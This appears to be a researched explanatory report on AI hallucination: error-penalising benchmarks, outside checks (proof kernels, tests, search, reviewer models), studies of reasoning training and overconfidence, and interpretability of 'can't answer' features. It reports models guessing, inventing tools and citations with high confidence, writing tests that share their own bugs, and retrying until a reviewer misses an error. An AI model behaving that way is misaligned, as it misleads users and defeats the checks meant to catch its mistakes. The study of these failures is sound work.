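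Training can reward guessing even without a leaderboard. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes the pressure that benchmarks exert when developers choose between finished models from the rewards that act during reinforcement learning. Suppose that a model trained with the GRPO method declines a hard mathematics problem in 15 of 16 attempts and guesses the right number in the other. The mean reward is 1/16, so the lucky guess gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each refusal about −0.26. Training then makes the guess more likely and the refusals less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero, so the reward does not favour the refusals. The formula determines the direction of this pressure, but the effect on a commercial model depends on what else its developer rewards.

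*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) raises a more radical objection, that incentives affect only the surface of hallucination. It attributes the problem to the transformer, the network design behind current language models, because it produces coherent continuations whether or not they are true. Kalai and colleagues also trace many errors to pretraining, so the disagreement is mainly about what happens after pretraining. The filter cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers by about two-thirds without altering its network, which is a large reduction for a surface effect. But about 9% of the questions still got wrong answers, and better incentives may not remove those.

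### Which benchmarks now penalise errors

The most prominent new benchmark with an error penalty is AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Its main index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of the first 40 models scored above zero. Anthropic's net score also sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 1, equal to the credit for a right one. With this penalty, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Kalai and colleagues note that this threshold doesn't suit every situation.

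The older benchmarks have changed much less. None of the ten in the survey appears to have added an error penalty to its headline score. In September 2026, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* still listed MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K as giving no credit for declining to answer.

Some testers state the scoring rule but don't penalise wrong answers. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page describes a revised version of SimpleQA whose prompt includes the statement "there's no penalty for being wrong". This is an open rubric with $L = 0$. It compares models' knowledge more fairly, because a cautious model no longer loses points by abstaining, but it doesn't measure whether a model can recognise when it should abstain.

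## The view that outside checks are the answer

Developers can assume that the model will keep making mistakes and check its output before it reaches the user, rather than try to make the model itself more careful by changing the scoring. For example, an invented package name does no harm if a program looks up every name and blocks the ones that don't exist. Chris Morris, the chief executive of the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, has similarly called on AI companies to make their models consult live, authoritative sources for facts that change over time, according to the Turkish news site TRT Haber.

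An *outside check* is a test of an answer by something other than the model's own say-so. Suppose a model gets 20% of its answers wrong, and a check catches 90% of the wrong answers but also rejects 5% of the right ones. The share of wrong answers among those that pass is then

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.10}{0.20 \times 0.10 + 0.80 \times 0.95} \approx 0.026$$

Now 2.6% of the answers the user sees are wrong, down from 20%, but the system rejects 22% of all answers. A *sound* check never passes a wrong answer, however bad the model is, which is the main attraction of the approach.

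How much an outside check helps depends heavily on what the system does after a rejection. Many systems let the model try again until an answer passes. Suppose the model always gets a question wrong, and the check has a one in ten chance of missing each wrong answer, independently of the others. The chance that a wrong answer passes within 20 attempts is then $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. A check that never passes wrong answers would reject all 20, so retrying would waste only time and money.

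### Proof checkers

Formal proof checkers come closest to soundness. Someone first writes the theorem in a formal language such as Lean. The model writes a proof in the same language, and a small program called the kernel checks whether every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps, rejecting the proof if any step fails. Readers then have to trust the kernel and the axioms, but not the model.

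The kernel does not check whether the formal theorem is the one the user had in mind. In Lean, for instance, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The school rule that $a - b + b = a$ is then false, because 2 − 3 + 3 equals 3, not 2. A theorem can also be true only because of such a convention, or because its assumptions contradict each other, and the kernel will still accept a proof of it. A person still has to read the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

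Some answers are easy to check without a formal language. A single multiplication, for example, would have confirmed the factors that o3-mini failed to find. But most questions people ask, such as when somebody was born or what a court decided, have no formal version and can't be settled from axioms.

### Running code and tests

To check a program, the system runs it in an isolated environment, records any error messages and compares the output with the expected results in a set of tests. It can then return the errors to the model for another attempt. This catches mistakes that stop a program, such as importing `AbstractChildWatcher` on Python 3.14, if the test machine has the same version of Python as the user's. It catches them only in lines that run, so a fault in a rarely used branch can go unnoticed for a long time.

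A program can run and pass its tests but still be wrong. Suppose a model writes a function that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. The function gives the right result for 2000, 2023 and 2024, so a programmer who tests only those years will see it pass. But it is wrong about 1900 and 2100, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400.

More tests help by a predictable amount. If a program passes 300 tests drawn at random from its real uses, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of them. This estimate doesn't hold if an attacker chooses the inputs or a programmer tests only the obvious cases, because those inputs aren't random.

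Letting the model write the tests is also risky. A model that treats every fourth year as a leap year will write a test that wrongly expects 2100 to be one, and its program will pass. The computer runs the code correctly, but the expected result contains the same error as the program. Tests are a fully outside check only if the expected results come from a source other than the model, such as a specification, an older program that works or a person who knows the rule.

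### Search and retrieval

For facts about the world, the usual remedy is to let the model look things up. The system turns the question into search queries, fetches web pages or passages from a private collection, and adds the most relevant text to the prompt. The model then writes its answer from that text, often with citations. This supplies information, but it is a check only when the system takes a claim the model has already made and looks for a source that supports or contradicts it.

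Search has nearly solved short factual questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 answered only about half of the same questions correctly from memory. About 3% of the test's own answers are probably wrong, so the score with search has little room to improve.

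Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to test language models on longer answers and more obscure facts. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model writes two follow-up questions as the user, so each conversation has three replies. The instructions require the tested model to cite a source for its factual claims.

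A program then selects up to five claims from each reply on law, research or medicine. For each claim, a judge (GPT-5-mini with a search tool) looks for the cited source and reads the relevant parts of the full text, including PDFs. It checks whether the reference is real and correctly described, and whether it supports the claim. Failing either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper but wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, when the test requires answers that don't change over time.

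For programming, the judge assesses the whole reply rather than sampled claims, and marks it as a hallucination if it contains an installation command, import or function call for something that doesn't exist. The table's first three columns therefore give the percentage of sampled claims that failed, and the last gives the percentage of replies marked as hallucinations.

| Model | Legal cases | Research papers | Medical guidelines | Programming |
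|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |

Search greatly reduced failures on research and medicine, where Opus 4.5's rate fell by nearly two-thirds. The failure rates for GPT-5.2's legal claims and Opus 4.5's programming replies rose slightly, but both increases are within the range of chance. About a third of the legal claims failed even with search on. In programming, running the code would have been a better check, because it immediately exposes most invented imports and functions.

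These percentages overstate how often the models said something false, because a true claim with the wrong citation also counts as a hallucination. Fan and colleagues also deliberately chose difficult material, and half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. Both models now have successors. The figures are more useful for showing which errors search removes than for estimating how often today's assistants are wrong.

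On the research questions, search removed most invented references. The share of claims with a bad reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. Claims that the source did not support remained much more common, at 51.6% and 29.5% respectively. A reader who only confirms that each cited paper exists will miss most of the errors. One reason for the unsupported claims is that the models could not open PDFs from their search results. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, so the models were probably describing papers they had not read in full.

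Errors also carry over from one reply to the next. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first reply reappeared later in the conversation, because the earlier replies were part of the prompt. A check after the final reply would be too late to prevent this.

Even when the documents are in the prompt, a model can be overconfident in its answers. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave Llama 3 8B, a small older model, questions together with documents and measured its confidence as the average probability of the words in each answer. Confidence typically differed from accuracy by about 32 percentage points, mostly because it was too high, and many of the wrong answers had confidence above 80%.

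### When the sources are poor

A search also has to find the right page. *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects questions for which web search returns conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results. Non-reasoning models such as GPT-4.1 scored close to zero on the hardest set, though Pham and colleagues chose those questions because such models failed them. Assistants also differ in what they find. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) compared four of them on 100 claims about topics prone to misinformation. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited unreliable ones more often on sensitive topics.

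Better sources can greatly improve fact-checking by language models. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 models had to predict which of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", PolitiFact's fact-checkers had given to each of more than 6,000 political claims. Reasoning and ordinary web search helped too little, but evidence that people had selected in advance raised the best system's score from 0.27 to 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This works poorly for a claim that began circulating an hour ago, because people need time to select the evidence.

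Citations can also make an error harder to notice. The Straits Times article *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that the start-up Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain a hidden one. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, and Anthropic asked to see the data in response, so the exact figures call for some caution.

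Ordinary web search also lets falsehoods through, sometimes more often than chatbots do. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions that reporters wrote with the monitoring company NewsGuard, based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Every chatbot rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Across all the questions, chatbots corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time, and they left falsehoods unchallenged less often than search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the search engines.

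### What still goes wrong in deployed assistants

Full Fact staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026, according to its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. TRT Haber lists the five chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance and not amplifying misinformation.

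Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods on the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented old information as current, or described a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave £8.86 as a weekly rate of asylum support, more than a year after it had risen to £9.95. Morris said that the chatbots used the same confident tone whether an answer was right, out of date or about something that hadn't happened yet.

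At least one of the chatbots, and probably most of them, had access to current information. Most gave correct figures for the number of migrants who arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026, which they could hardly have learned in training because the half-year had ended only weeks before. Gemini's wrong answer of 4 August also relied on recent data. It subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the 14,526 reported up to 1 August and got 12,210. The subtraction is correct, but the result still includes the arrivals on 1 August. DeepSeek's error about the prime minister looks more like the result of having no web access or not using it.

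A search would have corrected DeepSeek's answer but not Gemini's, because Gemini had already found the data. A calculator would have confirmed Gemini's subtraction. To catch Gemini's mistake, a checker would have had to compare the dates each figure covered with the dates in the question. A search may not correct the asylum rate, because it can return pages with the old figure, which may stay online for years.

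An earlier Full Fact trial compared AI models' answers before and after a good source appeared. Beginning in February 2026, reporters asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims they were about to fact-check, then asked again once the article was online. Full Fact lists 39 major errors over five months, 33 before publication and six after. Some models switched to the right answer and cited the new article. Others did not, and Grok corrected a false quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but wrongly added that he was not the mayor. OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used a developers' interface, not the products most people use. Google also said that when it repeated the test on the Gemini website, the site consistently rejected the same claims.

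### Repeated sampling with a vote

In the ten-week test, several chatbots were right on some days and wrong on others about when England had last won a major football trophy. The women's team won the European Championship in 2025, but some answers gave its previous win in 2022. Asking such a chatbot several times and comparing the answers would have revealed a problem without consulting a source.

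A voting system sends the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in the wording, and returns the most common answer. Take a yes-or-no question and five independent answers, each with a 20% chance of being wrong. The vote goes wrong if three, four or all five answers are wrong:

$$10(0.2)^3(0.8)^2 + 5(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 \approx 0.058$$

The error rate falls from 20% to about 6%. A stricter system that answered only if at least four of the five agreed would answer about 74% of the questions and get fewer than 1% of those wrong.

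As with the doctors reading scans, the benefit disappears if the errors are shared. A model that is always wrong on the same 20% of questions is still wrong on 20% under either system. Voting can even increase errors. Suppose the model is always right on three-quarters of the questions but wrong 80% of the time on the rest. Its overall error rate is 20%, but a vote of five raises this to about 24%, because the wrong answer usually wins on those remaining questions.

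Votes therefore work best against a faulty step that occurs in only some attempts. They do little when the model lacks the fact needed to answer a yes-or-no question and consistently leans towards the wrong answer. Open questions have more possible wrong answers, so invented answers may differ and give the system a reason to abstain, as the two-answer filter did in the SimpleQA experiment. For example, the three expansions of PGGB would not have produced a majority. But a vote among the five models in Churilov's study would have approved the 104 package names that all of them invented.

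### A second model as reviewer

A reviewer model receives the question, the answer and sometimes the sources, and returns a verdict or a list of faults. Unlike an interpreter or a proof checker, it can read a legal memo or a medical summary. Without sources, though, it can compare the answer only with its own memory, and current models tend to have the same gaps. The task is easier when the reviewer has the source, because it can compare the two texts.

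The judge in HalluHard is a reviewer of this kind, and Fan and colleagues measured how good it was. Two postgraduates separately checked more than 120 claims from ten replies about research papers, and the researchers compared the pair's agreed labels with the verdicts of three automatic systems.

| Comparison | Is the reference real? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One person with the other | 93.5% agreement | 92.5% |
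| Reviewer that reads full texts | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| Reviewer that reads only search snippets | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The automatic reviewers were very good at confirming that references exist, but even the best one disagreed with the human labels about one time in eight on whether a source supports a claim. Reading full texts instead of snippets seems to help, though the sample was small and the best and worst reviewers differed by only about seven claims. The two people also disagreed with each other on 7.5% of the claims, so part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as support.

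A reviewer that misses some errors is still useful if a person sees its objections and makes the decision. It is less safe when the first model keeps rewriting its answer until the reviewer accepts it. The system may then select an error that the reviewer cannot detect, as in the example of 20 attempts.

### Tasks with a cheap and sound check

Checks are easy to run and rarely wrong when the claim is narrow and an authoritative record or a fixed procedure can settle it. Examples include claims that a formal proof is valid, that a factorisation is correct, that a package or bacterial species is in an official list, and that a court case with a given name and number exists. A model's report of its own actions can also be checked this way if the system logs the tools it used. For such claims, the engineering problem is mostly making sure the check runs every time.

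Ordinary software can be checked easily with tests, but a program can pass them and still be wrong. Tests catch a large share of faults, but they cover only the behaviour somebody thought to test, and they cannot show that the user wanted a different program. Search is a similar check for short questions about stable, well-documented facts. It answers nearly all of them correctly, but the user depends on the source being right and up to date.

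There is no quick, reliable way to check the main conclusions of most professional writing. A program can confirm that a cited case exists, but deciding whether it supports the argument means reading it. The postgraduates needed around ten hours to check about 120 claims because they had to understand the papers first, whereas the automatic judge's searches for the same ten replies cost about 11 cents. Medical advice for a particular patient, the choice of a statistical method and news that no reliable outlet has yet confirmed are similarly hard to check. On such questions, the user still depends on the model to signal when its answer may be wrong.

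## Does training for reasoning make models overconfident?

Reasoning can help a model detect a doubtful answer, because the model can try a second method or recall a competing fact before it replies. But reasoning training mostly rewards correct final answers, and in 2025 several research groups found that it left models less likely to decline questions they should have declined. Other researchers found that reasoning models state their confidence more accurately than ordinary models. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because declining to answer and stating confidence accurately are different abilities.

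### The o3 episode

The dispute became public in April 2025, when OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini reported that o3 hallucinated about twice as often as its predecessor, o1, on PersonQA, a test of facts about people. The card doesn't define the denominator, so the last two columns of this table are calculated from its two figures on the assumption that both are shares of all questions.

| Model | Right | Hallucinated | Neither | Right, as a share of questions answered |
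|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 75% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 64% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 43% |

OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, and therefore more right and more wrong ones. The figures fit this. Out of every 100 questions, o3 answered about 29 more than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. o3 therefore scores higher than o1 if wrong answers carry no penalty, but lower if each one cancels out a right answer. The gap in hallucination rates was smaller on SimpleQA, at 51% for o3 and 44% for o1. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's high hallucination rate to its size, since small models know fewer facts, and said that the difference between o3 and o1 needed more research.

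The episode is poor evidence about whether training for reasoning makes models overconfident, because all three models are reasoning models. Willison doubted at the time that the rise deserved dozens of headlines, because OpenAI had disclosed so little about the test.

### Questions that have no answer

A better test compares the same model with and without reasoning training. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) did this with 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one, the model had to work out how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without being told the dog's weight. A model counted as abstaining if it declined to answer, expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing.

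AbstentionBench compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. They did worse even on mathematics and science questions with missing information, although they had been trained on those subjects.

The 24% figure comes from two pairs of models from early 2025, though people often quote it as a finding about reasoning models in general. The reasoning model in each pair had learned to imitate solutions written by other reasoning models and had not gone through reinforcement learning itself.

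The same paper's better evidence on reinforcement learning comes from Tülu 3, whose developers published a copy of the model after each stage of training. Abstention improved on most kinds of question while Tülu 3 learned from example replies and from pairs of preferred and rejected replies, then fell after reinforcement learning with checkable answers. A small language model classified which replies were abstentions, and its labels matched human labels only 88% of the time, so small differences in these results mean little.

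In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know. On unanswerable word problems, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%, and the other three models' rates ended at 1% or less.

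One of Song and colleagues' problems shows how such an answer comes about. Somebody writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, the average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. In the original problem the numbers start at 1, and the answer is 7. Their version leaves out the starting point. A model with the standard training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. This works if the numbers run from 27 to 44, but the problem doesn't give that range. The algebra is correct, so a reader who checked only that would accept the answer.

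### Tools the model does not have

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested a different kind of impossible request. Each of its 296 tasks needs a particular tool, such as a clock to find the current time. In one version of the test the model has no tools, and in the other it has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator. In both versions, the model should say that the task can't be done. The hallucination rate is the share of all tasks on which the model invents a tool or misuses the irrelevant one.

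The researchers used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use tools. Both versions were trained with the same data and reward, but only one had to write out its reasoning before it acted.

| Version of the model | Hallucination rate, no tool | Hallucination rate, irrelevant tool | Score on ordinary tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
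| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

This is the most direct evidence that reasoning itself can contribute. But the version that reasoned also learned far more from its training, as the last column shows, so part of the gap may come from how thoroughly it learned to call tools. In the test with an irrelevant tool, the instructions for reasoning models also told them to think and then call a function, which did little to encourage them to decline. The test with no tools didn't include that instruction.

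Both hallucination rates also rose when the researchers trained the same model on school mathematics without tools, so practice with tools was not the only cause.

The effect was much smaller in Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning users can switch on and off. With no tools available, switching it on raised the rate from 4.1% to 5.4% in the 8-billion-parameter version, a difference of four tasks, and from 5.1% to 8.8% in the 32-billion one. With an irrelevant tool, the rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8% in the smaller version and from 46.6% to 50.7% in the larger one. With no tools available, Qwen3 with reasoning on still had a far lower rate than Qwen2.5 had before any of this training, but with an irrelevant tool their rates were about equally high.

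### Confidence when the user asks for it

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied how accurately models state their confidence as a percentage when asked, which is a separate ability from declining to answer without being prompted. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same four base models, all of about 32 billion parameters, on six sets of questions.

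One of their measures is the *expected calibration error*. It sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 48 of them right, then gives 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 points and zero. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives a calibration error of $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.06$.

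The reasoning model was better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen had a calibration error of 0.042, against 0.129 for the ordinary Qwen2.5. The ordinary model gave more than 80% of its answers a confidence of around 85% or 95%. The reasoning model used more of the scale, though it rarely went below 55%.

A model's calibration error can fall just because its accuracy changes. For example, a model that always states 90% confidence becomes better calibrated as its accuracy gets closer to 90%. This does not explain the TriviaQA result, because the two models were almost equally accurate (73% and 72%). On another factual test, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its non-reasoning counterpart (57% versus 64%) but still had lower calibration error.

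The exact count of 33 may be wrong. The published figures for QwQ and Qwen3 with reasoning on are identical on every test and measure, which looks like a copying error. The other four reasoning models still show the same pattern.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. They found that four reasoning models from around the start of 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) were generally overconfident, often stating more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. But they tested no non-reasoning models for comparison, and a reasoning model can be overconfident while still being less so than the model it came from.

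The same study reports that models become more overconfident as they reason more deeply, but its results varied by benchmark. The experiment tested only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, each at three levels of effort, and their calibration improved on average across five benchmarks. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 points between the lowest and highest effort, and calibration error fell by 5.5. On SimpleQA, where the models mostly lacked the facts, accuracy barely rose and calibration error grew by much more.

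Mei and colleagues also looked at the questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the calibration error equals the average stated confidence. With more effort, it rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. More thinking therefore made these errors look more credible, but this alone doesn't prove that calibration got worse. When a model becomes more accurate, its confidence should rise, and some of the increase will fall on questions it still gets wrong.

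### Changing the amount of reasoning in newer models

Several newer tests change only how much a model reasons, keeping the model itself the same or nearly the same. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported factual errors in 4.8% of replies with reasoning and 11.6% without, with web search available in both cases. Reasoning may not explain the whole gap, because ChatGPT ran the two settings on separately trained models.

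*ConfidenceBench* tested a single GPT-5 model at three reasoning effort settings. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort. The score improved from low to standard effort but did not measurably improve beyond that. Like calibration error, the Brier score improves when a model simply gets more answers right.

*Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (Mobini, Algaba and Ginis, 2026) reports the largest of these tests, which concerns invented references. GPT-5.5 had to list 20 relevant references for each of 1,000 research papers without searching. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of references that matched a record in a bibliographic database from 78.3% to 84.8%, and reduced the share with no plausible match from 12.4% to 6.8%.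 The improvement appeared in every field of research.

GPT-5.5's summaries of its reasoning were also more cautious at high effort, but this caution didn't help to identify bad lists. At a given level of effort, lists with more cautious summaries were no more likely to be accurate.

Results are mixed when models have to estimate quantities. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked models for ranges that should contain the true figure 95% of the time. No model's ranges contained it more than 44% of the time at any reasoning effort setting. Overconfidence showed no significant overall trend with effort across nine reasoning models, and the non-reasoning models were about as overconfident. *QuantSightBench* (2026), which tests forecasts, found that more effort generally improved the ranges but did little for GPT-5.1.

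*Beyond Calibration* (2026) provides the clearest recent result in the other direction. It asked models for their confidence before and after they solved a problem. On logic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration error rose from 0.341 before solving to 0.472 after, and its confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. This was unusual, because confidence stated after solving was often more accurate than confidence stated before, and on trivia questions solving made little difference.

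These experiments test the effect of using reasoning rather than of training for it. Testing that training requires copies of a model from before and after it, and companies do not publish such copies of their commercial models. The evidence on training therefore comes from open models, most of them small. No one appears to have repeated the AbstentionBench comparison on current commercial models.

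### Three proposed mechanisms

Most explanations start with a reward that depends only on the final answer, so "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B through such training and tested it on competition mathematics. Accuracy improved, but average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and was high even for wrong answers. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that rewarding correctness does not produce calibration and that developers have to train for it separately.

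*The Missing "I Don't Know"* uses the same mechanism to explain why mathematics training led Yin and colleagues' model to invent tools. In this account, the model learned to produce a number every time, and this habit carried over to requests it should have declined. This is a plausible interpretation of the earlier experiment, but the paper doesn't test it. Before-and-after comparisons show that abstention falls during training. They don't isolate the effect of the reward, because training introduces the problems, the reward and the long reasoning chains together.

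Another explanation is that the training contains *too few unanswerable problems*. Song and colleagues tested this by replacing 10% of their training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. Qwen2.5-7B then declined to answer 81% of the unanswerable word problems, compared with 1% after the standard training. Its accuracy on ordinary mathematics fell by 0 to 8 points, depending on the test.

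The models became more willing to decline even though a wrong guess on an answerable problem still earned 0, the same as "I don't know". This makes the shortage of unanswerable problems the best-supported of the three explanations, at least for small models. The smallest model hardly changed until the share of unanswerable problems reached 30%.

The retrained Qwen2.5-7B refused 94% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, a type of question absent from its training. But all the answerable questions in the study came from mathematics or science, so the model may also have begun to refuse factual questions that it could answer.

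The remaining explanation is that models use long chains of reasoning to defend an early guess. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) hypothesizes that a longer chain becomes more consistent with itself, which leads the model to report higher confidence. Mei and colleagues similarly suggest that deeper reasoning reinforces a mistaken line of thought, but they did not test this directly.

An experiment by Yoon and colleagues comes close to testing this. They had another model cut parts out of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning chains, then asked R1-Distill-Qwen for its answer and confidence again using the edited chains. The table gives the calibration error on two sets of factual questions.

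| Chain shown to the model | TriviaQA | NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.195 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.262 |
| Without alternatives and changes of direction | 0.161 | 0.341 |
| No chain | 0.150 | 0.359 |

The chain in the third row contains only the case for the final answer, and it left the model about as badly calibrated as no chain, so a one-sided chain does produce overconfidence. But the model's own chains were not one-sided, and they improved its calibration. In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen kept the same correct answer, Cleisthenes, throughout. Its confidence rose when it recalled a supporting fact, dipped when it considered Pericles, and recovered when it ruled Pericles out.

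The length of the reasoning chain alone seems to matter less. When Yoon and colleagues made models continue reasoning by adding "Wait" to the end of the chain, calibration did not reliably improve. Mei and colleagues had more success by giving the finished chain to a model in a new session and asking it to find flaws. In one case, o3-mini or a similar model was 75% confident that a sculpture was commissioned in 1961 (it was 1969), and confidence fell to 20% after the review. Such reviews improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident, so unexamined early guesses can't fully explain the problem.

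### Why the findings differ

The most important difference between the studies is what they measured. In AbstentionBench, R1-Distill-Llama abstained less than its non-reasoning counterpart. In the tests by Yoon and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen stated its confidence more accurately than its counterpart did. DeepSeek made both models with the same recipe, so the training probably makes models less likely to abstain and also better at stating their confidence.

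This is possible because a model can express doubt in its chain of thought and leave it out of the reply. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed uncertainty while they worked and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models can internally recognize, to some extent, whether a problem is solvable, but fail to abstain when it isn't. Asking for a percentage gives the model a way to report its doubt. Most users never ask for one, and they receive a confident wrong answer.

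The distinction between missing facts and missing steps only partly explains the results. It fits Mei and colleagues' findings, where deeper reasoning helped with science problems and hurt calibration on obscure facts. But Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning improved calibration on factual questions too, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 became more overconfident on logic, where extra steps ought to help most. GPT-5.5 also invented fewer references when it reasoned, although invented references look like a clear case of missing facts. This is probably because the model could choose what to list. Reasoning can't supply a title the model never learned, but it may help it choose titles it remembers well.

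The rest of a model's training probably matters more than whether it reasons. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini are both reasoning models from OpenAI, yet on SimpleQA GPT-5-mini declined more than half of the questions and o4-mini almost none. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, also a reasoning model, avoided inventing missing tools far more often than Opus 4.6 did. The 2025 experiments are good evidence that rewarding only right answers to solvable problems makes small models less willing to decline, but they don't show that this is unavoidable when developers also train for abstention.

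The problem persisted in 2026, when Sánchez tested models from six companies. They gave 167 wrong answers and stated a confidence above 80% for 72% of them. The test had no non-reasoning models for comparison, so it can't show whether reasoning increased or reduced overconfidence.

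## Can a model be trained to admit what it does not know?

Reasoning models often express doubt in their chain of thought and then answer anyway, so some confident wrong answers may come from failing to act on doubt rather than lacking it. Training can correct this only if the model's internal activity differs between questions it can answer and questions it can't. Several research groups have looked for such a difference, and others have changed the training reward to favor admitting ignorance.

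### Signs of ignorance inside the network

In March 2025 Anthropic published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small non-reasoning model, on its Transformer Circuits Thread site. The researchers broke the model's internal activity into *features*, patterns that each tend to appear with one recognisable thing, such as a sport or an unfamiliar name. They then traced which features strengthen or weaken which others.

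When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it could find no record of a sports figure with that name. But outside the chat format, it completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". In a chat, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. A familiar name activates other features that suppress them, which is why Haiku could answer "Basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan.

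The researchers tested this explanation by changing the features directly. When they strengthened the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened the same features during the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

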